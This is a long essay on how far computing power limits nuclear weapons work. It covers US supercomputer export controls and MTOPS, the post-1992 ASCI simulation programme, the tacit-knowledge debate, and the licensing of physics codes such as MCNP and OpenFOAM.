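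The Defense Department's list of critical technologies, however, called high-performance computing an "enabling technology" for modern warfare and important in developing weapons of mass destruction. GAO presented this as inconsistent with Commerce's view. Reinsch replied that an enabling technology is very different from a choke point. He had the stronger argument, because a fast computer can help a weapons programme that would manage without one.

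The departments also agreed more on policy than these phrases suggest. Reinsch said that the Defense Department itself had recommended the plan President Clinton adopted in 1995. According to him, the Pentagon bought less than a tenth of what the computer companies sold, and wanted them to earn enough abroad to pay for the research that kept American forces ahead. Reinsch was hardly neutral, since his department promoted exports as well as controlling them. The Pentagon sent no witness, but it wrote to GAO to defend the decision and insist that it had considered the risks.

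GAO most strongly criticized the evidence for the decision. The administration had relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by Commerce and Defense. *Building on the Basics* concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and impossible to control, and that the same would be true at 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis to support this. The study defined "uncontrollable" partly by whether government and industry were willing to pay for controls, but never estimated the cost. It was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, but did not; the principal author told GAO that the government had too little information. Officials also could not document why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers, when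 the study held that anything below 4,000 was already beyond control.

Reinsch answered that the market had since proved the study right. His own figures give this only partial support. By September 1998 manufacturers had sold only a few thousand computers worldwide in the range from 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS. GAO had also found that American companies dominated the market and that the Japanese and German governments had controls much like Washington's, so a country such as China could not buy freely elsewhere. But GAO was applying a legal test of whether foreign suppliers could match American ones in quantity and quality. Reinsch pointed out that a weapons programme might need only four or five machines, or perhaps ten. His staff had found dealers in several countries offering second-hand computers above 2,000 MTOPS on the web.

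On the evidence available in 1995, GAO was right that the study had not proved its case. The study's prediction was somewhat early for 7,000 MTOPS but was more accurate after that. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

The Stanford team's second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), was more cautious. It set out three conditions for worthwhile controls: there must be important military problems that need a fast computer, hostile or worrying countries able to work on them, and something about the computers that makes control possible. It found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because it was increasingly hard to find an application that clearly met all three conditions. If the Energy Department was right about personal computers,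 designing a simple nuclear weapon does not meet the first condition.

The House select committee on China, chaired by Representative Christopher Cox, was much more worried. In 1999 it judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and that American machines might help it exploit design information stolen from the United States. China had obtained hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS since the 1996 change. But the committee also wrote that such computers were not necessary to design nuclear warheads, and that the exact value of machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS was unclear. It admitted that it was difficult to determine the specific military uses China made of them. The public version of its report therefore gives little support for the claim that China was using the computers for nuclear weapons work, though the classified version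 may contain more.

### Clusters

While the US government debated limits on single computers, engineers were learning to build clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked by a network and working on one problem. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the government set a new limit of 28,000 MTOPS for China and Russia. A buyer could therefore use parts that needed no licence to build a cluster rated at two and a half times the limit.

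GAO concluded that the system was ineffective. Livermore's analysts had already warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". They estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and that the best commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos said people in China and India, among other countries, knew how to build clusters. Running a cluster was harder, because without a manufacturer's software its owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be much less of a problem for countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour.

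How much a cluster helps depends on the calculation. Monte Carlo transport suits a cluster very well because each simulated particle's history is independent of the others, so a hundred computers can each follow a separate batch of neutrons and combine their results at the end. Hydrodynamics is harder to divide among computers. Neighbouring cells affect each other at every time step, so the computers must keep exchanging results over the network, and the slowest link can hold up the whole calculation.

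### A 1964 supercomputer and a 2026 laptop

The leading machine of 1964 was the Control Data 6600. It performed about 3 million floating-point operations per second, according to michalbrennek, in *CDC 6600*, a hobbyist's history, and it remained the fastest computer in the world until 1969. (The same history says that Livermore received the first one in 1965, a year later than the date in Sidney Fernbach's list.)

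For the 2026 laptop, suppose that it has eight processor cores, each ticking 4 billion times a second, and that each core can complete 16 full-precision floating-point operations per tick. These are unremarkable figures for a good laptop without a special graphics chip. Its theoretical peak is

$$8 \times 4 \times 10^9 \times 16 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{11}$$

operations per second, or about 510,000 million.

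| Machine or limit | Millions of operations per second | What the figure counts | Multiple of the 6600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Data 6600, 1964 | 3 | Floating-point operations, approximate performance | 1 |
| Military limit, 1996 | 2,000 | Theoretical operations (MTOPS) | about 670 |
| Civilian limit, 1996 | 7,000 | Theoretical operations (MTOPS) | about 2,300 |
| Laptop, 2026 | 510,000 | Full-precision floating-point operations, theoretical peak | about 170,000 |

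The multiples are rough because the three measures differ. MTOPS counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The laptop's figure counts only full-precision floating-point operations, but it assumes all eight cores are busy all the time. A physics code that often waits for data from memory may reach only a small fraction of that speed.

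At a twentieth, the laptop would perform about 26,000 million useful operations per second, still nearly four times the 1996 civilian limit and about 8,500 times the speed of the 6600. A calculation that took the 6600 a day would take the laptop about ten seconds.

The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in speed. By the square-root rule, 8,500 times as many Monte Carlo histories make the statistical error only about 92 times smaller. An engineer computing the airflow round a wing in three dimensions gains less, because halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many of them and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. With 8,500 times the speed, the engineer can make the cells a little over nine times narrower, which may still be too coarse for the smallest eddies.

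### What replaced MTOPS

By 2001 hardly anyone defended the measure. GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all wanted to drop it. The think tank argued that no single number could describe what a networked system could do. Experts proposed counting processors, using a standard test program, or restricting only machines on the published list of the world's 500 fastest. Others suggested controlling software instead, but most officials thought the programs they could control were already secret or proprietary. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computers altogether, but kept them because the 1997 law required it.

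In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, agreed to replace MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". This measure counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and weights the total by the type of processor. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The United States adopted the measure in 2006. It suits scientific computing better than MTOPS did, but it is still a theoretical peak, and a buyer can still link together machines that fall below the limit.

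The target of the most important American controls on computing power changed in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence, the equipment for making them, and parts for supercomputers. Nuclear weapons were one concern, along with other advanced weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. The rules defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform at least 100,000 trillion full-precision operations per second within a set volume. That equals the combined theoretical peak of nearly 200,000 of the laptops described above. Commerce has since revised the rules for chips, but they still concern machines far more powerful than an ordinary personal computer, and there is no serious proposal to require licenses for laptops.

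### How much speed alone explains

By 1998 at the latest, computer speed was no longer a serious part of the calculation gap for a simple weapon design. The Energy Department's one sentence is thin evidence by itself, but the Commerce Department and the House select committee, which disagreed about almost everything else in computer exports, both accepted that weapons designers could do without high-performance machines. A typical new PC processor in 1998 was rated at about 500 MTOPS, roughly a thousandth of the 2026 laptop's theoretical peak, so whatever margin Energy's analysts saw then is now very large.

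Computing speed probably stopped mattering for such designs well before 1998, though no document gives a date. Even in the 1960s, slow computers did not hold back the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment.

Established nuclear states may want more detailed calculations of more complicated weapons, and they have measurements that make those calculations worth doing. Export controls could delay these states for a while by denying them the fastest computers, and the supercomputer rules of 2022 still partly aim to do this. The controls could do little about a newcomer with modest aims, which was the case the Nth Country Experiment had examined.

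A fast computer also helps a newcomer less than the comparison with 1964 suggests, because extra speed doesn't correct errors in the cross-sections.

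## After 1992: why laboratories with supercomputers still rely on old test data

Throughout the Cold War the American weapons laboratories had some of the fastest computers in the world, but they still checked their predictions with more than 1,000 nuclear tests. The last American test was on 23 September 1992, and President Bush declared a moratorium nine days later. President Clinton extended it, and in 1995 he endorsed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate did not ratify it.

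After testing ended, the laboratories' directors still had to tell the president every year whether the weapons were safe and would work as expected. The weapons were staying in service longer than planned, and the factories could not always make replacement parts identical to the old ones. In *Delivering Insight*, the official history of the computing programme that followed, Larzelere (2009) compares the laboratories to car engineers who may never drive a car again but must guarantee that every car in the fleet will run.

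### The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative

Before 1992 the laboratories could manage with fairly simple codes, because tests would reveal the errors. Most of these codes assumed perfect symmetry, which reduced the problem to one or two dimensions. Cracks and corrosion are not symmetrical, so calculating the effects of ageing required three-dimensional codes and much faster computers.

The Energy Department created the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to supply them, with funding from October 1995. Its first programme plan called for a prompt shift from "nuclear test-based methods" to methods based on computation. An early calculation at Livermore had put the requirement at more than 100 trillion floating-point operations per second. The laboratory's most powerful computer then managed 13.7 billion, so the target was over 7,000 times higher. (The 2026 laptop described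 earlier has a theoretical peak about 37 times that of Livermore's old machine.)

The programme's name conveyed urgency because its staff were ageing. The laboratories would need to validate the new codes, which were to replace testing, against the old test data, and only a limited number of scientists and engineers had worked on tests and knew how to interpret the records. The laboratories expected most of them to leave within ten years. Vic Reis, who ran the department's weapons programmes, told a meeting of scientists and computer companies in 1994 that they had "a 10-year window".

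ASCI spent over $5.2 billion in its first decade, more than 80 per cent of it on researchers. In 2005 Livermore commissioned Purple, a computer with more than 12,000 processors that reached the target of 100 trillion operations per second. BlueGene/L, delivered the same year, had over 131,000 processors and a peak speed of 360 trillion operations per second. Five university centres worked on unclassified problems, such as exploding stars and solid rocket motors, to show that simulation on this scale could produce sound science.

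Larzelere concludes that ASCI met all its major goals. He reports that the simulations led to several important discoveries, and that weapons scientists looking at new results remarked more than once, "Oh, so that is how it works." He was one of the programme's early leaders, and Livermore commissioned his history, so this is an insider's view. It is much harder for an outsider to tell how accurate the weapon simulations were than to confirm that the computers were as fast as promised.

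### What the JASON review found

In 2003 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the programme's computing needs after a Senate committee asked for a study of them. Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues (2003), in *Requirements for ASCI*, found that scientists wanted about twice as much computing time as the machines could supply, so managers had to ration it. The codes typically ran at between 0.5 and 15 per cent of a machine's peak speed. The reviewers expected that within ten years the most demanding jobs would need a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, 50 times that of the largest machine then in use, and they saw no reason to think demand would stop there.

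However, the reviewers wrote that "no foreseeable calculation can substitute for experiment." An experiment can reveal something that nobody thought to put into the equations. Some of the physics was poorly understood at very small scales, and in some problems the result depended on starting conditions that nobody could know in enough detail. The reviewers thought it impossible even to define a "sufficient" level of computing.

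The reviewers also doubted that the largest calculations were the most useful. A simulation that takes months gives a scientist one answer, while a series of smaller ones, in which the scientist changes one input at a time, shows which inputs matter. The reviewers thought the laboratories needed this kind of understanding most. They praised two Livermore scientists, Omar Hurricane and Bill Moran, for stepping back from the big codes to reexamine their problems. Hurricane's work could make certain simulations much faster, and Moran's gave programmers new benchmarks for verification.

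Some of the demand for computing came from choices about what the weapons should do. The government still required them to work under extreme conditions that planners had specified during the Cold War, and some of the heaviest calculations went into proving that they would. Schwitters and colleagues suggested reviewing those requirements, since relaxing one might allow a simple solution without extraordinary simulation.

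### Why a fitted code is less reliable far from its data

Weapon codes use simplified models of whatever is too small for the grid, as the wing codes do for turbulent eddies. Scientists tune adjustable numbers in these models until the results match measurements.

The stopping distance of a car shows why a code tuned in this way becomes less reliable further from its measurements. Suppose that the true distance in metres is

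$$d = v + \frac{v^2}{16}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance the car covers in the second before the driver reacts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. An engineer who does not know this formula measures three stops at town speeds and fits the best straight line through them, $d = 2.5v - 8.3$.

| Speed | True distance (m) | Straight line (m) | Error (m) |
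|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h), measured | 12 | 11.7 | −0.3 |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h), measured | 21 | 21.7 | +0.7 |
| 16 m/s (58 km/h), measured | 32 | 31.7 | −0.3 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 45 | 41.7 | −3.3 |
| 32 m/s (115 km/h) | 96 | 71.7 | −24.3 |

Between 29 and 58 km/h the line is off by at most about 0.7 metres, so the engineer has good reason to trust it there. At 115 km/h its prediction is 24 metres too short.

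Knowing the right physics helps, but it isn't enough. Suppose a second engineer has the correct form of the equation and has to find the driver's reaction time and the strength of the brakes from a single measured stop, 32 metres at 16 m/s. The true values, a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², fit that measurement exactly, but so do half a second and 5.33 m/s². At 32 m/s the first pair gives 96 metres and the second gives 112. A second measurement at 8 m/s would show which pair is right, because the first predicts 12 metres and the second predicts 10. But even the true values apply only to the road conditions in which the engineer measured them. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs 160 metres to stop from 32 m/s, while the dry-road formula still gives 96.

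A large archive of old tests is valuable because a code can match one test through errors that cancel, but is much less likely to match many different tests that way. Schwitters and colleagues describe an effort called baselining, in which the laboratories simulated a great many past tests and tried to remove the special adjustments that differed from one test to the next. Baselining used by far the largest share of ASCI's resources.

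Six years later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. Its *Report on Advanced Computing* (2009) called simulation the main tool for combining test history, laboratory experiments and weapon designers' expertise. The board expected possible changes to the stockpile to move the weapons further and further from the ones the United States had tested. Many people thought that significant changes would require codes that could predict a weapon's performance, and the board judged that the programme was unlikely to produce them with the money it expected to get.

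### The argument from tacit knowledge

The Defense Science Board's list includes designers as well as data and experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, had already argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designers know things that no document or code contains. They concluded that if nobody designed weapons for long enough, the skill would be lost when the last designers died. A later generation would have the papers but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

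The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. They described codes of between 100,000 and a million lines, which they used only after the codes had reproduced the results of earlier tests. After a new test, the scientists adjusted the code to fit. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and they did not know why. One interviewee explained that most measurements gave only the sum of everything that had happened, so several different models could account for the same result.

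The designers said they filled the remaining gap with judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which approximations would do. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Younger designers asked colleagues who had seen many tests what looked wrong in their simulations. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s; another counted about seventy.

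An earlier pause in testing gave the interviewees a reason to worry about the next one. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958, and confidence in the codes grew, especially as some senior staff left. One interviewee recalled that the young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated some effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile.

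People in this position have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them, and many of them also argued against a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both points, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that codes were enough. This makes the testimony more credible, although it all comes from within the profession.

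The history of weapons programmes partly supports them. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because turning the physics into a working object raised so many practical problems. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and still took four years to make its copy, slightly longer than the original project. But it also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken.

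Livermore is a better example, since it could draw on American stocks of material. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first left its supporting tower standing, and photographers from Los Alamos photographed it before Livermore's staff could pull it down. A third test in 1954 released less than a tenth of the energy expected, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. Inexperience was probably only part of the cause, because Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those Los Alamos had tested, which made the existing test data less useful to its designers.

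### Replies to the argument

The strongest objection to the argument is that first weapons have usually worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian tests all seem to have succeeded, most of them with little personal help from an earlier programme. The United States dropped one of its two 1945 designs on Hiroshima without testing it first, and South Africa built weapons without a nuclear test. North Korea is the likely exception. Its first test, in 2006, released less energy than a kiloton of TNT, and most analysts considered it a partial failure.

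These successes show that a capable state can recreate the skill, but not that it can do without it. Britain had more than 1,000 people on weapons work at the start of 1952, the year of its first test. France had more than 750 in 1957 and about three times as many two years later. The record of first tests also overstates how often programmes succeed, because governments tend to wait until their scientists are confident, and programmes that get stuck never appear in it. Iraq bought computers and specialised equipment, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained relevant programs, but it had no weapon when the Gulf War ended its effort in 1991. Two of its main weaknesses were a shortage of skilled people and a failure to produce enough nuclear material, so its case doesn't show how much the lack of skill mattered by itself.

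Critics can also object that the interviewees were describing unusually demanding weapons. American designers had spent decades making weapons smaller and lighter, until some were "near the cliff", meaning that a small change in conditions could spoil their performance. Larzelere quotes John Immele, a deputy director of Los Alamos, calling them "the Ferraris of the nuclear-weapons age". A simpler design needs less precision, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the view that much of the physics is "quite forgiving". In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

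Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building a crude nuclear weapon would be fairly easy for anyone who obtained the material. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed that the work needed specialists in several fields and people with practical experience. Nobody is known to have tried it, so both views remain informed opinions.

A third reply, which has some merit, is that better simulation may replace some of the judgement. According to Schwitters and colleagues, by 2003 the simplified models inside the codes had improved and scientists needed less tuning to match results. The Defense Science Board reported that the new computers and experiments had resolved many questions left by earlier tests and had helped teach a new generation about design. A scientist who can run a thousand simulated cases may learn some of what an older colleague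 learned from a career of tests.

But that scientist is using codes that older colleagues checked against real explosions. The laboratories did not think that simulation had made experts unnecessary. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible for the American stockpile, worried that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus". *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, reports that senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos said the stockpile's reliability rests in the end on expert judgement. Advocates of disarmament also still consider such expertise important. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard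 to reverse.

### An advanced stockpile and a first crude device

The accuracy a calculation needs depends on how much room there is for error. The American laboratories express this by comparing a weapon's margin, the distance between its expected performance and the point of failure, with the uncertainty in their knowledge. They can be confident as long as the margin is much larger than the uncertainty.

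Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will hold 10 tonnes, but the calculation could be wrong by 30 per cent either way, so the real limit may be anywhere from 7 to 13 tonnes. That uncertainty matters a great deal for a 9-tonne lorry, which should not cross until someone has improved the calculation or tested the bridge, but hardly at all for a 3-tonne van, which can cross safely.

The United States wants to vouch for compact weapons, some with tight margins, after decades of ageing and under conditions it hopes never to meet. ASCI's cost and its continuing dependence on test data are good evidence that computing alone cannot give a state that much confidence, but they are poor evidence about a government that would be satisfied with a single device of uncertain power. Livermore's reviewers in 1967 objected to the Nth Country physicists' confidence in their predicted yield, but a government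 with modest aims might not have cared.

Part of the American experience does apply to a beginner. The engineer in the example knows that the error is at most 30 per cent, presumably because someone has compared such calculations with real bridges. A beginner with no test data can't reliably tell whether its calculated answer is wrong by 30 per cent or by a factor of three, so it can't be sure that its margin is large enough, even for a simple design. The Energy Department's analysts made a related point in 1998 when they ranked good test data above fast computers. A beginner could test a device to find out, but a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and a single result would leave the beginner in the same position as the engineer with one measured stop.

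## How physics codes became public, and what using them still requires

In the 1960s David Dobson and Robert Selden submitted each calculation as a written request, and Livermore's staff ran it. An engineering student in 2026 can run neutronics and fluid-flow codes on a laptop as coursework. Engineers, hospital physicists and academics developed this software over about sixty years for their own purposes, and the US government still controls access to some of it.

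### How the codes spread

In 1962 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg recommended a shared repository of radiation safety information, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. ORNL opened one that year as the Radiation Shielding Information Center. The centre, now called the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), says it covers shielding against radiation from sources including reactors, accelerators, outer space, weapons and medical facilities. Laboratories give the centre their programs, and it checks, packages and distributes them.

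According to Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, the centre has more than 2,000 packages in its collection and over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries. Over about a decade it sent 44,381 packages to recipients in the United States, 1,746 to Canada, 1,211 to France and 146 to China. Universities request its most popular code, the Monte Carlo program MCNP, more often than any other class of customer does. Timothy Valentine, who has directed the centre since 2012, links the rising demand to larger enrolments in nuclear engineering and to departments that rely more on simulation. The centre sent 3,861 packages in the 2023 fiscal year, 1,484 of them to universities, according to an updated presentation with the same title (Valentine, 2024).

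In the late 1970s, physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center released EGS, a Monte Carlo code that applied the same methods to electrons and X-rays. They designed it for accelerators, but hospital physicists adopted it to calculate the dose a patient receives in radiotherapy, because a radiotherapy machine is a small accelerator.

Fluid-flow software had a larger market, since most branches of engineering have to move air or water. Companies began selling general-purpose packages in the early 1980s. Reactor engineers also needed more specialised codes that follow water and steam through an entire cooling system during an accident. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), power companies, regulators and foreign organisations spent some thirty years developing such codes. By the late 1990s reactor designers, utilities, regulators, fuel companies and universities were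 all using them, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998).

### Three ways to obtain a code

OpenFOAM, a fluid-flow package that began at Imperial College London, has been open source since 2004. An engineer can download it without giving a name and use it to check whether a planned tower will make the pavement below dangerously windy. The engineer can also read how it solves the equations, change it and pass the changed version on. Its maintainers therefore cannot know who all its users are.

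CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives its Monte Carlo code FLUKA free to non-commercial researchers who register their name and institution and agree to the licence terms. Physicists at the ion-beam therapy centre in Heidelberg have used FLUKA to calculate how beams of protons and carbon nuclei deposit energy in tissue, as a basis for planning cancer treatment.

RSICC reviews the applicant and the purpose before it sends anything. Applicants state every citizenship they hold, give an email address at their organisation (not a Gmail address) and describe the type of calculation and its application. Valentine's examples of acceptable purposes include checking that commercial reactor fuel cannot start a chain reaction in storage or transport. RSICC also screens the organisation against government lists of barred parties. In 2023 the standard fee was $950, which the centre waived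 for nuclear engineering programmes at American universities.

Approved users then sign two documents. Under RSICC's *Single-User Software License*, only the named person may use the code, and only for the stated purpose while working for the stated employer. Users may modify the code but may not pass it on, with or without their changes. In RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, they warrant that their work has no direct or indirect connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The form, dated June 2016, excludes citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Administrators of a shared computer also need licences, because they could open the files.

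Open source makes verification easier than the other two arrangements do, because thousands of strangers can look for bugs and publish test problems. RSICC's advantage is that it keeps a record of who has which code. For an ordinary shielding study, the difference to the user is mostly paperwork and waiting time.

### Legal controls in 2026

RSICC's conditions are based largely on the Energy Department's rules about assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, usually known as Part 810. The rules cover technology and help that could contribute to producing plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium outside the United States. Because power reactors make plutonium as they run, the rules cover much of reactor engineering. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, "technical data" includes computer codes that can "directly or indirectly affect" the production of these materials.

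For many countries, Part 810 requires only a report. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) puts the number of such destinations at 51, now that Thailand has joined the list. The Secretary of Energy must approve transfers to other countries, and transfers anywhere that involve enrichment, reprocessing or a few other sensitive activities. The Secretary must consider, among other things, whether the recipient could get something comparable elsewhere, which was also a central question in the computer export controls of the 1990s. No approval under Part 810 covers work that a person knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help anyone design, make or test a nuclear explosive.

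Giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as a transfer even if nothing leaves the country. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, a company may need authorisation to give this access, but not if the employee is a U.S. permanent resident.

Part 810 also does not apply to publicly available information and technology, or to the results of fundamental research. The Commerce Department's export rules, which cover a much wider range of goods with both civil and military uses, treat software similarly. According to Berkeley Lab, unclassified software counts as published, and so falls outside those rules, once it is publicly available with no restrictions on redistribution. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* notes an exception for some encryption software.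 An open-source package such as OpenFOAM should easily qualify as published, but a code whose licence forbids redistribution probably does not, even if it costs nothing.

The exemption for published material does not always cover a person who explains it. Part 810 counts instruction, training and "working knowledge" as assistance, and the Energy Department warns that an unpublished interpretation of public information may fall under the rules. An American consultant could therefore need permission to teach a foreign reactor programme to use a code that the programme had downloaded legally. This is hard to enforce, because officials cannot monitor every conversation between engineers.

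These controls can keep a code from an applicant who is under sanctions or who admits to an unacceptable purpose, and can delay others while the Energy Department reviews the request. They also create records. Valentine reports that the FBI, federal prosecutors and the department's inspector general have used RSICC's records to investigate its customers. He adds that the centre has distributed more than 150,000 packages "without issue". But a distributor usually learns of misuse only if somebody detects it, so the lack of known problems is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred.

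Under the controls, RSICC still cannot see what a licensee calculates or bring back copies already sent. In February 2024, Valentine expected the Energy Department to assert its authority soon over SCALE, Oak Ridge's package for reactor and fuel safety, including past versions. His 2023 presentation had listed SCALE as controlled on one slide and left it out on another. RSICC had distributed over 11,000 copies since 2010. A new ruling could change what their owners may lawfully do with them, but the copies would still exist. American rules also cannot stop foreign authors who have no connection with the United States from publishing their own codes.

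The weapons laboratories protect their own design codes by classification, a much stricter system, and none of the three civil routes offers them.

### What the user has to do

Suppose a hospital is installing a radiotherapy machine behind a concrete wall 105 cm thick, and a physicist has to calculate the X-ray dose in the corridor on the other side. The code will track the X-rays, but the physicist has to decide almost everything else.

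The physicist first has to establish how many hours a week the machine will run, where it will point, and whether anyone sits in the corridor all day or people only walk through it. The physicist also decides what to leave out of the model. Light fittings hardly matter, but a cable duct through the wall might. If the wall lets through a thousandth of the radiation and the duct lets through a hundredth, the dose beside the duct is ten times the dose elsewhere. A model without the duct won't show this, however many X-rays it simulates.

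Next the physicist writes the input file, which specifies the geometry, materials, source and outputs. Codes usually reject a misspelt command, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong number that looks reasonable. If ordinary concrete has a density of 2.3 grams per cubic centimetre and the physicist types 3.2 by mistake, the code is unlikely to flag it, because some special shielding concretes are that dense. In this example the wall would then appear to reduce the dose about 15,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so the calculated dose would be 15 times too low.

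The physicist can find an error like this with a rough estimate. If each 35 cm of ordinary concrete cuts the dose tenfold, 105 cm should cut it a thousandfold, so a calculated factor of 15,000 needs explaining. Two other common checks are drawing the geometry from the input file and removing the wall from the model to see whether the dose in an empty room falls off with distance as it should. None of these checks would reveal the missing duct, but a colleague who has walked through the building might notice it.

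A physicist who asks the code only for an average can also miss a high local dose, even when the calculation is correct. If the corridor is 10 metres long and the duct affects only half a metre of it, the average dose along the corridor rises by 45 per cent, but a receptionist whose desk is beside the duct gets ten times the normal dose.

Finally, the physicist judges whether the answer is plausible, which takes some experience of similar rooms. A dose just below the legal limit needs a more accurate calculation than one far below it.

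### Same code, different answers

The best-known evidence that these choices matter comes from reactor-safety engineers. They had run many exercises in which several teams calculated the same experiment, often with the same version of the same code, and got different predictions. The code accounted for only part of the difference. D'Auria (1990) named this the user effect in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, and the term is still used.

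Many of the exercises were International Standard Problems, organised by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Karwat (2000) summarised the first 43. In a typical exercise, the organisers choose an experiment at a test facility, which is an instrumented, scaled-down reactor cooling system. One used the French facility BETHSY to imitate a two-inch break in a cooling pipe while the high-pressure emergency water supply was out of action. Each team receives a description of the facility and the starting conditions, builds its own model and calculates how the pressures, temperatures and flows will change. In a blind exercise, the organisers withhold the measurements until the teams have submitted their predictions.

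The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wrote that in several of these exercises, results from users of the same code "varied widely, regardless of the code used". An earlier review for the agency had concluded that users had a dominant effect on the predicted behaviour. A serious weakness of the 1998 report is that it doesn't quantify the spread. It is good evidence that the user effect was large enough to worry regulators, but it can't be used to estimate how wrong a novice will be or how much better an expert will do.

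The agency also defines the user effect broadly, as any difference between calculations that share a code version and a specification. It acknowledges that the computer and the compiler (the program that translates a code into machine instructions) can change the results too, so some of the "user" effect has nothing to do with users. In other comparisons, the teams used different codes. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions*, a paper on a European Community exercise, describes six teams that modelled one test with five codes. At most two of the teams can have shared a code, so the exercise could show that modelling choices mattered but could hardly separate the effects of the users from those of their software.

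The causes are easier to establish than the size. Most of these codes treat a reactor as a network of pipes and tanks, with flow in one direction through each. A real reactor vessel is three-dimensional, so the user has to decide how to divide it, and two competent users may divide it differently. The user may also have to choose between heat transfer formulas, estimate the friction at a bend, account for small leaks around the main flow and make sure the model is steady before the simulated accident begins. Sometimes the description of the facility is incomplete and the user has to guess what is missing.

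Even the length of the time step can matter. Suppose a metal part is 500°C hotter than the water around it, and the difference shrinks at a rate of 10 per cent per second. After ten seconds the true difference is 184°C. A simple code calculates the rate of cooling at the start of each step and holds it constant until the next.

| Time step chosen by the user | Calculated difference after 10 seconds |
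|---|---|
| 1 second | 174°C |
| 2 seconds | 164°C |
| 5 seconds | 125°C |
| 10 seconds | 0°C |

Four users with the same code and the same specification would report four different temperatures. A careful user would keep halving the step until the answer stopped changing. But if that user had picked a formula that put the cooling rate at 8 per cent instead of 10, the answer would settle on the wrong value, 225°C.

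Some of the spread comes from differences in users' skill. Experienced users know where a code is weak and compensate for it in the input file. This can improve a prediction but makes the result harder to interpret, because a good match with the experiment may then be due as much to the user as to the code. The agency warned users against forcing a match with unrealistic values. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*, an early journal article, points out that this subjective element could become crucial when regulators rely on such codes to license reactors.

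### Remedies

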